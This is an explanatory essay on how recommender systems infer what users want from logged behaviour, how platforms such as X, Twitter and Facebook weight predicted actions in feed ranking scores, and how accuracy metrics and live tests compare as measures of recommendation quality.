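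Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner likes Doritos too much and has decided to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that Doritos get eaten whenever they are available and starts ordering large bags. Its predictions are accurate, but the owner eats more Doritos than they want to. More data would help the pantry predict what the owner will eat, but would not correct its mistake about what the owner wants. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms that learn from behaviour fail to reflect people's preferences when psychological biases affect their decisions.

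Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". Choices can differ from preferences even without temptation. For example, people explore new things less than would be good for them, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. A recommender that matches the variety in someone's history will also offer too little of it.

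Kleinberg et al. propose two ways to improve these inferences. The first is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking is close to automatic, while reading to the end or writing a comment is more deliberate. A plain prediction is most likely to mislead on content where these behaviours diverge. The second is to survey a small sample of users, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to similar users and items. If a survey found that 50-year-old pantry owners regret their Doritos and 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, the pantry could apply that rule to people who weren't surveyed.

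Neither proposal fully solves the problem. Even the most deliberate behaviour in the log may be somewhat biased, and the data do not show how much bias would remain if people thought harder still. Estimating that requires a psychological model that predicts the size of a bias as well as its direction, and Kleinberg et al. knew of no formal technique that combined such models with machine learning. They think an imperfect inversion can still be useful. For example, correcting for position bias improved search rankings even though position is only one of the reasons people click.

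### Treating value as a hidden variable

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) made an earlier attempt at inversion, using Twitter's notifications, in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not, and estimate the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did. To connect V to the logged behaviour, they need an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning they are willing to assume. They use the "See less often" button and assume that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

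With the button as an anchor, designers can estimate how strongly a reply indicates value, instead of deciding in advance how much it should count. To use invented figures, suppose users value half of all notifications, never press the button on those, and press it on 2% of notifications overall. They must then press it on 4% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on only 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, which is a tenth of 4%, then about a tenth of those notifications are unvalued. A reply therefore implies about a 90% chance that the user values the notification.

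This shortcut assumes that people are equally likely to press the button on an unvalued notification whatever else they did with it. The assumption fails for clicks, because people often open a notification to find out what it is and then press the button. If they press it on 6% of the notifications they click on, the same arithmetic gives a 150% chance that a clicked notification is unvalued.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. A model that treated all behaviours as independent given value produced mostly negative probabilities. Another model included prerequisites, such as opening a tweet before replying, but omitted the link from opening a notification to pressing the button, and it estimated most behaviours to be evidence against value. The estimates became plausible once they added that link.

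They fitted the final model to three days of notifications. It estimated the probability of value at 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link, 93% after a reply and 95% after lingering for more than 12 seconds. The model also accounted for how behaviours combine, which an ordinary weighted sum cannot do. A long stay in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but 64% if they were already in the app and had clicked on it in the notifications tab.

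The percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. To estimate how clicking relates to value, the team compared notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this a heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks will raise clicks for reasons other than value. Their main check was whether the model ranked the behaviours in a sensible order. This is weak support, because they had already revised the model after an earlier version gave implausible results. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey responses but report no such comparison. The model also treats an angry reply as a sign of value when the user doesn't press the button.

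### Using whether people return

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for value in a different part of the log, the times at which people come back. They assume that a worthwhile session makes a person more likely to return for a long while afterwards. A session that was merely moreish, meaning hard to stop but of little use, has an effect that fades quickly. Their model gives the rate of visits at time t as

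λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

where μ is a base rate and the sum runs over the past visits, at times t′. The number of further visits that a session is expected to trigger is α₁ through impulse and α₂ through utility. Each depends on how well the session's content matches one of two vectors for the user, one for impulsive tastes and one for considered tastes. The β's set how fast the effects fade, and β₁ is larger than β₂.

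In most of their simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. If both α's are 0.25, a session at first adds 1.0 to the visit rate through impulse and 0.25 through utility. One unit of time later, these have fallen to 0.02 and 0.09. Quick returns are therefore mostly evidence about impulse, and later ones about utility.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that enough data will recover both vectors if the two effects fade at different speeds, the content is varied enough, and what the user sees does not depend on when earlier visits happened. The last condition is hard to meet for a recommender that revises its slate after every visit.

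Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data generated from their own model, one simulated user at a time. The estimates improved with more data, but those of the two vectors were very inaccurate when both effects faded equally fast. That comparison used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions, over a million visits by a single user. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, since no individual could supply so much. In the simulation, recommending by the estimated utility vector achieved the highest possible utility. Recommending by the sum of the two vectors, the researchers' stand-in for engagement, achieved roughly half of that once impulse and utility were even slightly opposed.

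The results do not establish that real people return in this pattern. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that utility and long-term retention go together, but they leave long-term addiction out of the model, so a habit that brings someone back for months could be mistaken for utility. Staying away is also ambiguous. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines with extended use, so the user can leave even though the content was good. Ana might also stop opening the app because she has learned to bake.

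### Profiles written in words

A language model can describe a user in sentences. In *From Atom to Community* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system keeps a separate note for each of a user's interests and links it to the clicks or purchases behind it. To improve the notes, a language model uses them to guess which of two items the user chose, compares the guess with the real choice, and either revises a note or writes a new one. The system also groups similar notes from different users, so that someone with a short history can benefit from other people's notes, much as in collaborative filtering. On three recommendation datasets, the system was more accurate than the earlier methods it was compared with.

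Ana could read such a note and object to it, which she could hardly do with the numbers (0.2, 0.9). But training checks only whether a note helps predict her choices, and "enjoys light comedies" may predict the same films as "puts on comedies when too tired for anything else". Liao and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth about preferences that could be used to correct the notes directly.

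In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer the motives behind a person's behavior. Their system takes screenshots of the person's computer use over several days, and a language model describes what the person did. A model then looks for recurring patterns and tensions among a day's observations, proposes explanations, and repeats the process across days. One observation can support several explanations. A conventional profile recorded that one participant used a timer website for work sessions. The new system inferred that this participant often used productivity tools in reaction to a backlog, and that using them did not always lead to work.

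Nine participants gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to 3. The inferred motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, while statements from an existing profiling method averaged −0.37. The motives scored 1.30 for accuracy and the existing method 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with so few participants it is quite possible that the motives really are less accurate.

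In a second test, an AI agent proposed ways to help 12 other people with their current tasks. Proposals based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. The scores record opinions of the proposals, and Zhao and colleagues did not check whether acting on the proposals left anyone better off. They suggest that a social media feed could also use inferred motives, for instance by showing fewer boastful posts to someone prone to comparing themselves with others, but they did not test a feed.

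Asking people whether an explanation fits them is a more direct check than predicting their next click, but it has limits when the explanation is supposed to tell them something new. One participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. That might reflect real insight, but people also tend to accept vague descriptions of character as accurate descriptions of themselves. Also showing participants explanations inferred from someone else's screen would help distinguish these possibilities.

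Some errors were easier to spot. The system treated one man's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not see this as a problem. Another participant, recorded during spring break, felt the results described who she was that week.

Users can also say what they want. Since October 2026, Facebook has let people describe their interests and give feedback in their own words, and according to Trattner, Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. If Ana writes that she wants fewer baking disasters and then watches the next one to the end, the system still has to determine whether her request or her viewing better reflects what she wants.

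## The ranking score: how predicted behaviours are weighed

Large feeds order posts by a ranking score, which is a weighted sum of the behaviours that a model predicts:

score = Σ wₐ × P(a | user, post)

The sum runs over the actions a that the model predicts. P is the probability that this user takes that action on this post, and wₐ is the action's weight. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post's score falls as their predicted probability rises. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the ranking, because doubling every weight would double every score and leave the order unchanged.

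Suppose a feed has two posts for Ana. One is a photo of a friend's sourdough loaf, which she has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to. In the other, a stranger insists that home baking is a waste of time. She has a 4% chance of liking that one and a 2% chance of replying. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 1, the scores are:

loaf: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.005 = 0.055

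argument: 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.040

The loaf ranks first. If the platform raises the weight on replies to 5, the loaf scores 0.075 and the argument 0.120, so the argument ranks first. The order flips when the weight passes 2, even though Ana and the posts stay the same.

The score can also include reports, with a weight of −234. If Ana has a 0.02% chance of reporting the argument and no chance of reporting the loaf, the argument's score falls by 0.047 to 0.073, just below the loaf's again.

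### The weights that Twitter and X published

Twitter released part of its ranking code in 2023. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the formula for weighing predicted behaviours in a readme file, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a retweet 1. A reply had a weight of 27 in CSMaP's account, but 13.5 in later lists. The largest positive weight, 75, was for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

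X released new code in January 2026, in which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, now predicted the actions. Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Researchers told Engadget that the code was of little use for understanding how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The May readme in xAI's *X algorithm* again describes the score as a weighted combination of predicted probabilities, but that release left out the numerical weights, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

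X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, describes the code that trains and runs the model and a configuration file containing the weights. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a separate reading of the code, gives the same values for likes, replies, copied links and reports. In a statement reproduced by Social Media Today, X described the release as "the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline".

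| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | no weight listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, combined with mutes and blocks | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | see above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | see above | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

The weight of a reply thus fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. The August figures are probably out of date already. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026) puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. These figures come from one X user's reading of the code, made with the help of an AI model. Outsiders also cannot check that X's servers run exactly what the company publishes.

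### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

After the August release, some users divided the size of the report weight (234) by that of the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction to the code the next day. The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. According to X, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score at all. If a typical post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the predicted like adds 0.025 points and the predicted report subtracts about 0.012.

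Real reports still have an effect because they become training data. According to X's code comments, as Antipov relates them, a negative reaction mainly changes what people with similar behaviour see. It counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, which makes it harder for a group to suppress a post by sharing its link and reporting it together. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still affect moderation and other systems outside the formula.

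### What the model learns and what the company sets

The probabilities come from data, but the company chooses which actions to predict and how to weight them. JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code, compared with the fifteen in X's earlier documentation. X predicts whether a user will linger on a post but gives that prediction a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the score. Each predicted second of viewing, however, adds 0.004 points, so ten predicted seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like.

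After computing the sum, X multiplies it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow, which would lower the score of the stranger's argument from 0.120 to 0.090. If one author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. These rules seem at odds with X's claim in its readme that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is an input to the model, such as a count of how often Ana has liked a given author's posts. The model now finds such patterns in her history, but people still set the weights and multipliers.

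Publishing the weights therefore discloses only part of how the feed behaves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued of the 2023 release that data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on different data. X's August release came with synthetic data for experiments. An outsider can see that a reply counts for 5 but cannot find out which posts the model expects Ana to reply to. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a researcher argues that biases that would once have been visible in the code can now be inside the trained model, because it learns from whatever has drawn attention before.

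### How companies choose the weights

According to Twitter's explanation, quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company first set the weights so that each action would contribute roughly the same amount to the average score, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Under the original rule, if people like 5% of the posts they see and reply to 0.2%, a reply needs 25 times the weight of a like. An action may therefore have a large weight because it is rare rather than because the company values it.

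A model can learn to predict replies because the log records who replied. The log doesn't record how good a post was overall, so the weights can't be learned the same way. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) described YouTube's solution in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*. The system predicted engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. It multiplied the predictions together instead of adding them, and engineers tuned the weights by hand.

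Companies try out new weights in A/B tests, comparing results such as retention (whether users keep coming back) and revenue. The results often conflict. For example, a higher weight on replies might raise the number of comments by 1% but lower time spent by 0.2%. The test can establish both effects, but somebody still has to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

Measuring retention also takes a long time and many users. If 80% of users return in a given month, a test needs about 2.5 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points, and it takes at least a month. Companies therefore look for proxies, meaning behaviours that appear sooner and predict the long-term result. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, searched the logs of a Google platform with billions of users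 for such proxies. They compared people who initially visited equally often and looked for behaviour that predicted more frequent visits five months later. But behaviour that predicts return may not cause it. People who explore many topics may come back because they are curious, and if so, showing everyone else more variety would do little for retention. The researchers therefore also tested the patterns in a working recommender.

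Another approach is to ask users to rate what they have seen. Cristos Goodrow, then a YouTube vice-president of engineering, gave the company's account in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. It later began asking viewers to rate videos they had watched from one to five stars, and counted time as "valued watch time" only if the video got four or five. Most viewers are never surveyed about most videos, so YouTube trained a model to predict how they would have answered. The predicted answer can then be used in the ranking like any predicted behaviour.

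YouTube checks the model by holding back some survey answers and comparing them with the model's predictions. This is a sound test for the kind of people who answer surveys, but it gives less assurance about people who always dismiss them, because the training data includes none of their answers.

A recent change at X shows how a company can adjust one weight to fix a problem caused by another. A Stanford-led study had found that X's algorithm counts outrage as interest. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company already knew people who replied angrily to posts were being shown more posts that angered them, and that the prediction of replies contributed most to this. In July 2026 X had therefore increased the weight on replies to friends' posts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Bier as calling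 this a "15x boost", but in the code JOPR found a bonus of 15 points on top of the usual 5, which makes the weight four times as large. The bonus applies only to original posts by people the user follows who also follow the user.

In Ana's feed, the bonus would raise the score of her friend's post about the loaf from 0.075 to 0.150, well above that of the stranger's argument. The argument's score would stay the same, but it would move down the feed. Bier said that ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger, fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data that others could use to check this.

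### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a much larger change of this kind in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and news. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the *Wall Street Journal* obtained Facebook's internal point system and described it in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a significant comment or message was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the people interacting were. The points measured the amount of interaction and not its tone, so a post that started thirty quarrels could score the same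 as one that started thirty friendly conversations.

Facebook's researchers soon warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread. One Polish party told the company that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. This is one party's estimate and explanation of its own posts, so it is weak evidence of how much the algorithm altered political posts in general. It is better evidence that people who post for a living had noticed the new weights and acted on them.

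Facebook spent the next few years revising the formula. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article, uses internal documents to trace the weight of the angry-face emoji, which had counted for five likes since 2017. Facebook's data scientists found that posts which attracted the emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company cut the weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Some staff had resisted earlier cuts because they feared losing engagement. After the cut to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on the site did not fall.

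In 2021 Facebook also announced that, for political posts, it would put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment or share. The weight of an action can therefore depend on the subject of the post. In effect, Facebook conceded that a comment on an election doesn't indicate the same thing as a comment on a friend's wedding photo.

### Advertisers and creators

Advertisers influence the score most through which behaviours the platform chooses to predict. A feed that keeps people active has more chances to show them advertisements, and CSMaP links Twitter's emphasis on engagement to its advertising business. Platforms rank the advertisements separately. Meta's guidance for advertisers gives a formula similar to the feed's: the advertiser's bid, multiplied by the estimated probability that the user takes the action the advertiser wants, plus an allowance for the advertisement's quality.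 If a bakery bids $5 for a sale and Ana has a 1% chance of buying, the first part is worth 5 cents.

Advertising can also change the order of ordinary posts. According to JOPR, a program on X separates the ranked posts into those considered safe for brands to appear beside and those that are not. It can then move posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable ones, so Ana does not always see posts in order of their scores.

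Several of X's rules affect how audiences are divided among creators. If an author has fewer than 1,000 followers and a new post has had fewer than 1,000 views, X can lift the post to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. Without a rule like this, the model would have little data about newcomers. The Knight First Amendment Institute reported that in 2023 Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. If only likes counted, a fourfold boost would give a post that Ana had a 3% chance of liking the same score as an unboosted post that she had a 12% chance of liking.

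Since creators respond to the weights, a platform also has to consider how easily they can induce the behaviour it rewards. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) modelled this mathematically in *Choosing the Right Weights*. In their model, users do best when the platform favours behaviours that reliably indicate value and that it can predict without much error. Creators as a group do best when it favours behaviours that reliably indicate value and are hard to manipulate, since otherwise they all spend effort on manipulation whose effects cancel out.

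X appears to be addressing the replies that creators solicit. According to Mick, the company now labels posts that push people to reply, and says that predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force because the public code does not include the final switch for it.

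## Two standards of quality: predicting behaviour and serving users' goals

Choosing the weights in a ranking score requires some idea of what a good recommendation is. Most published research judges a recommender by how accurately it predicts what users do. Another standard is how well it helps users achieve their goals. The two standards often agree, because people mostly click on things they want, but a system can perform well on one and badly on the other.

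### Measuring accuracy

Researchers usually test accuracy by hiding part of a log of user behaviour. They train the recommender on the rest and compare its predictions with what users did in the hidden part. They call this offline evaluation because no user sees the new recommendations.

Suppose the hidden part contains Ana's ratings of five videos, which the recommender has put in this order:

| Position | Video | Predicted stars | Ana's stars |
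|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baking disasters | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 | Sourdough | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Oven repair | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Knife sharpening | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Football | 2 | 1 |

Root mean squared error, or RMSE, measures how far the predicted ratings are from the real ones:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (predicted − actual)²]

The squared errors are 2.25, 1, 0.25, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.9, so the RMSE is 0.95 stars. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* loosely describes RMSE as the average error. However, squaring gives large misses extra influence, and the baking disasters alone account for half of the total squared error.

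Precision at k is the share of the top k items that are relevant. If a video counts as relevant when Ana gives it at least four stars, two of the top three are relevant, so precision at 3 is 67%. Recall at k is the share of all relevant items that appear in the top k. Both of Ana's relevant videos are in the top three, so recall at 3 is 100%.

Neither measure depends on the order within the top three. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, gives more credit for relevant items near the top:

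DCG at k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG at k = DCG at k ÷ the DCG of the best possible order

Here i is the position and relᵢ is 1 for a relevant item and 0 otherwise. Ana's list has a DCG at 3 of 0 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13. The best order would put sourdough and oven repair in the first two places, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG of Ana's list is 1.13 / 1.63 = 0.69. Moving the baking disasters to third place would raise the NDCG to 1, while precision at 3 would stay at 67%.

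These measures can rank systems differently. If the recommender lowered all its predictions by one star, the RMSE would rise to 1.22, but Ana would see the same list. RMSE also treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five, but *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) points out that users may not rate that way.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could cut the RMSE of its system, Cinematch, by 10%, from 0.9525 to 0.8572. In 2009 it awarded the prize to a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, whose system achieved 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. Another team matched that score but submitted 20 minutes later.

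Netflix did not put the winning system, which combined hundreds of models, into use. *Big & Personal* (2013), which Amatriain wrote while working at Netflix, reports that the company tested some of the new methods and found that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. By then Netflix had also moved beyond predicting ratings. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that when the company sent DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. With streaming, Netflix could record what people watched, when, and on which device.

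But the contest did improve Netflix's recommendations. The team that led after the first year had combined 107 algorithms. Netflix took the best two, adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and was still using them in 2013. Together the two had an RMSE of 0.88, about three-quarters of the way from Cinematch's to the target. Reducing the error by the last few hundredths was much harder, possibly because people rate inconsistently. Amatriain notes that this inconsistency limits any system's accuracy, and that the limit was fairly close to the prize threshold.

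### Offline scores and live tests

Offline evaluation can underrate a new recommender even if predicting behaviour is the only goal, because the hidden part of the log only records responses to what an older recommender showed. Suppose a new system picks ten videos for Ana and she would watch six of them, but the old system showed her only two of the ten. At most two of the picks can count as successes, so the measured precision is 20% at best, when the true figure is 60%.

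Conversely, standard tests on logged choices can overestimate a recommender's accuracy, because the recommender has already influenced those choices. *Do recommender systems benefit users?* (2015) found this effect in a simple model where users either choose for themselves or follow recommendations.

An offline test at Netflix might rank the catalogue with 100 variants of an algorithm, using data recorded until two days ago, and then check how high each variant placed the videos that members have played since. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that Netflix relied heavily on such tests "for lack of a better option", but that they did not predict the results of live tests as well as the company would have liked. Intuition could also fail to predict live results. Of two rows of titles similar to *House of Cards*, people tended to prefer the one that included the original British series, but the one that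 gave more weight to popularity did better in a live test.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) measured part of this problem in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They ranked about a hundred versions of common recommenders twice, first on ordinary logs and then on much fuller feedback from a smaller group of users. For films, the fuller feedback came from 51 people who said how interested they were in a large pool of titles. For short videos, it covered 99.6% of the possible pairings of 1,411 users with 3,327 videos.

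They measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if there is no overall agreement and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For lists of ten films, tau was at most 0.29, so the two rankings agreed on at most about 65% of pairs of systems, compared with 50% for guessing. The system that did best on the fuller data never placed higher than 23rd on the ordinary log. For short videos, tau was between −0.17 and −0.59 for every design they tried, so the system that ranked higher on the ordinary log tended to be the worse one.

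The short-video result may be partly due to the set-up. Some of the systems were designed for ratings, so Parajuli and colleagues had to treat the fraction of a video watched as a rating. They also could not split the video data by date. They did not run a live test, so their results concern the sparseness and bias of logs, not any change in behaviour that new recommendations would cause.

An improvement on an offline metric can come with a gain on one live measure and a loss on another. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) built one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, and tested it at OTTO, a German online shop. For two weeks they gave five random groups of customers different settings, covering 26.5 million impressions. Each 1% increase in recall at 20, an offline metric, went with a 0.9% higher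 click rate but a 0.2% lower chance that a click would lead to a purchase. The shop still sold more items overall.

Wilm and Normann also found an offline measure that predicted purchases per click, so the gap is not inevitable. The delivery company iFood reports in *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (2025) that offline accuracy closely tracked live results in its three most recent experiments. Three experiments are few, but iFood avoided the main source of error by testing on a sample designed to be unbiased.

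Other companies have found the link less reliable. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of a paper from the travel site Booking.com, says that a better model did not necessarily bring in more business. Sometimes the old and new models mostly agreed, so few customers saw any difference. In other cases the new model was better at attracting clicks that did not turn into bookings.

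*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) found that live tests can pick the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation does. In a live test, the two algorithms serve different people, so chance differences between the groups add noise to the comparison. Offline evaluation uses the same logged data for both algorithms, so many of their errors cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that each live estimate has a standard error of 1 and the two are independent. The difference between them then has a standard error of 1.4. If each offline estimate has a standard error of 2 but their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.9. This advantage does not help if the logged data are biased towards one algorithm.

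### "Being accurate is not enough"

Better data could fix many of these problems. *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* (2006), by Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan, raises a deeper objection, that the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful. The paper imagines a travel site that recommends only places the user has already visited. The site might rank those places exactly as the user would, and so score very well on hidden ratings, but it would not help the user plan a trip.

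*A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) gives the same example and suggests that a system should predict what users will do next as well as know their tastes. Such predictions would help someone who never goes to the same place twice. But if a family goes to the same seaside town every summer, the most accurate prediction of their next trip is that town, and they don't need a recommender to find it. *Recommender Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about film rentals. A list can be 100% accurate but have little value to the customer or the rental company, because the customer would have rented those films anyway.

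McNee and colleagues' other examples concern whole lists. Looking up a Robert Heinlein novel on Amazon produced a list full of his other books. Each may be a good suggestion, but someone who likes Heinlein probably knows he wrote others. Accuracy measures score items one at a time and add up the results, so variety doesn't raise the score. McNee and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers were more satisfied with more varied lists of books, even though those lists were less accurate. They add that new users may need some familiar suggestions before they trust a system, while experienced users may want something they haven't heard of.

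One response is to add measures of novelty and variety to the accuracy score. This helps, and Netflix did something similar by offering varied rows to suit different moods and members of a household. But someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for variety, and that depends on what the recommendations are for.

### What counts as serving a user

Technology companies often say they give people what they want. In *What Does It Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani examine why this claim is unclear. What people do can differ from what they say they want and from what they would want on reflection.

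Suppose Ana plans to be asleep by eleven. At half past ten she opens the app, which shows her a compilation of baking disasters and then another, and she watches until twenty to twelve. Judged by revealed preference, meaning what she did, the app served her well, because she could have stopped at any time and didn't. The advantage of this standard is that people have to give something up when they act. Ana gave up forty minutes of sleep to keep watching, whereas she could have said in a survey that she values sleep without giving up anything.

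In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that revealed preferences reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as what people value. Someone who puts a career before relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. If a company has learned how to keep Ana watching, its success counts under this standard as evidence that she wanted to watch.

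The app served her badly by the preference she would have stated at half past ten. She might have answered differently at midnight, or if asked whether she enjoyed the videos. People may also describe the person they would like to be. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, Netflix customers ask for as much choice as possible and thorough search tools, but what works is a few compelling choices, simply presented. Netflix judged what "works" by viewing and cancellations, so this shows that requests are a poor guide to behaviour, but not that customers were wrong about what they would prefer.

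A third standard is what Ana would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts. She might regret the evening, or decide that it was what she needed after a hard day. This standard comes closest to the user's utility, as opposed to the recommender's reward. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what a person would conclude under ideal conditions. Edelman and colleagues argue that choosing those conditions is a matter of judgement. Somebody has to decide how much information is enough and which influences count as distortions, and preferences alone don't determine the answer.

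They show that no correction is neutral, but some are much easier to defend. Hardly anyone would say that Ana wanted a video she opened because its thumbnail showed a recipe the video did not contain. It is much less clear whether to discount a choice she made when tired. Edelman and colleagues propose that systems represent what people value and why, instead of just ranking what they prefer, but describe this work as still mostly theoretical.

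Well-being is a separate standard, because what is good for a person can differ from what they want. If Ana's late night left her exhausted, it may have been bad for her even if she would happily do it again. Researchers can ask about sleep, mood or satisfaction with life, but they have to choose which of these matter and over what period. Lerman argues that research should measure behaviour, preferences and values separately, because treating them as interchangeable risks mistaking engagement for welfare.

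Other people also have a stake in what Ana sees. A news publisher may want readers to see an important story that few would choose, and a new baker needs some viewers before anyone can tell whether the videos are good. Even a perfect measure of what is good for Ana would not determine how much of her attention the baker should get. In *What Are You Optimizing For?*, Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe cases in which companies changed recommenders to serve aims such as diversity, fairness, well-being and factual accuracy. They found that companies tended to deal with one problem at a time and seldom involved users or others affected.

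### The case for accuracy

Accuracy has practical advantages that the other standards lack. Anyone with a log can compute it, while most academics have no access to live tests. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) adds that researchers can repeat each other's experiments on shared data and compare methods under identical conditions. Measuring accuracy is also fast. Netflix's live tests typically ran for two to six months and compared five to ten variants, so the company needed a way to choose which variants to include.

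Parajuli and colleagues' results limit the argument from comparability, because a comparison under identical conditions can still favour the wrong system. The results do not rule out using accuracy to screen out poor candidates, as Netflix did, provided that the final choice is based on a live test.

Even when behaviour can be measured, designers must choose which behaviour to measure. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that counting hours watched gives far too much credit to long series, while counting different titles may give too much to films. They could not tell whether starting to watch sooner was good for members. A faster start might mean better suggestions, but fuller descriptions might delay the start by leading people to skip a poor choice and find a better one later.

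Netflix judged its value to members by whether they kept paying. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that because members can easily cancel, maximising subscription revenue is close to maximising the value members get. The argument is stronger for a subscription service than for a free app funded by advertising, because subscribers regularly have a reason to consider whether the service is worth the price. But people also keep subscriptions out of habit, and Netflix's retention was already so high that only a substantial improvement could change it by even 0.1 percentage points. The company therefore also used viewing time, which was strongly correlated with retention.

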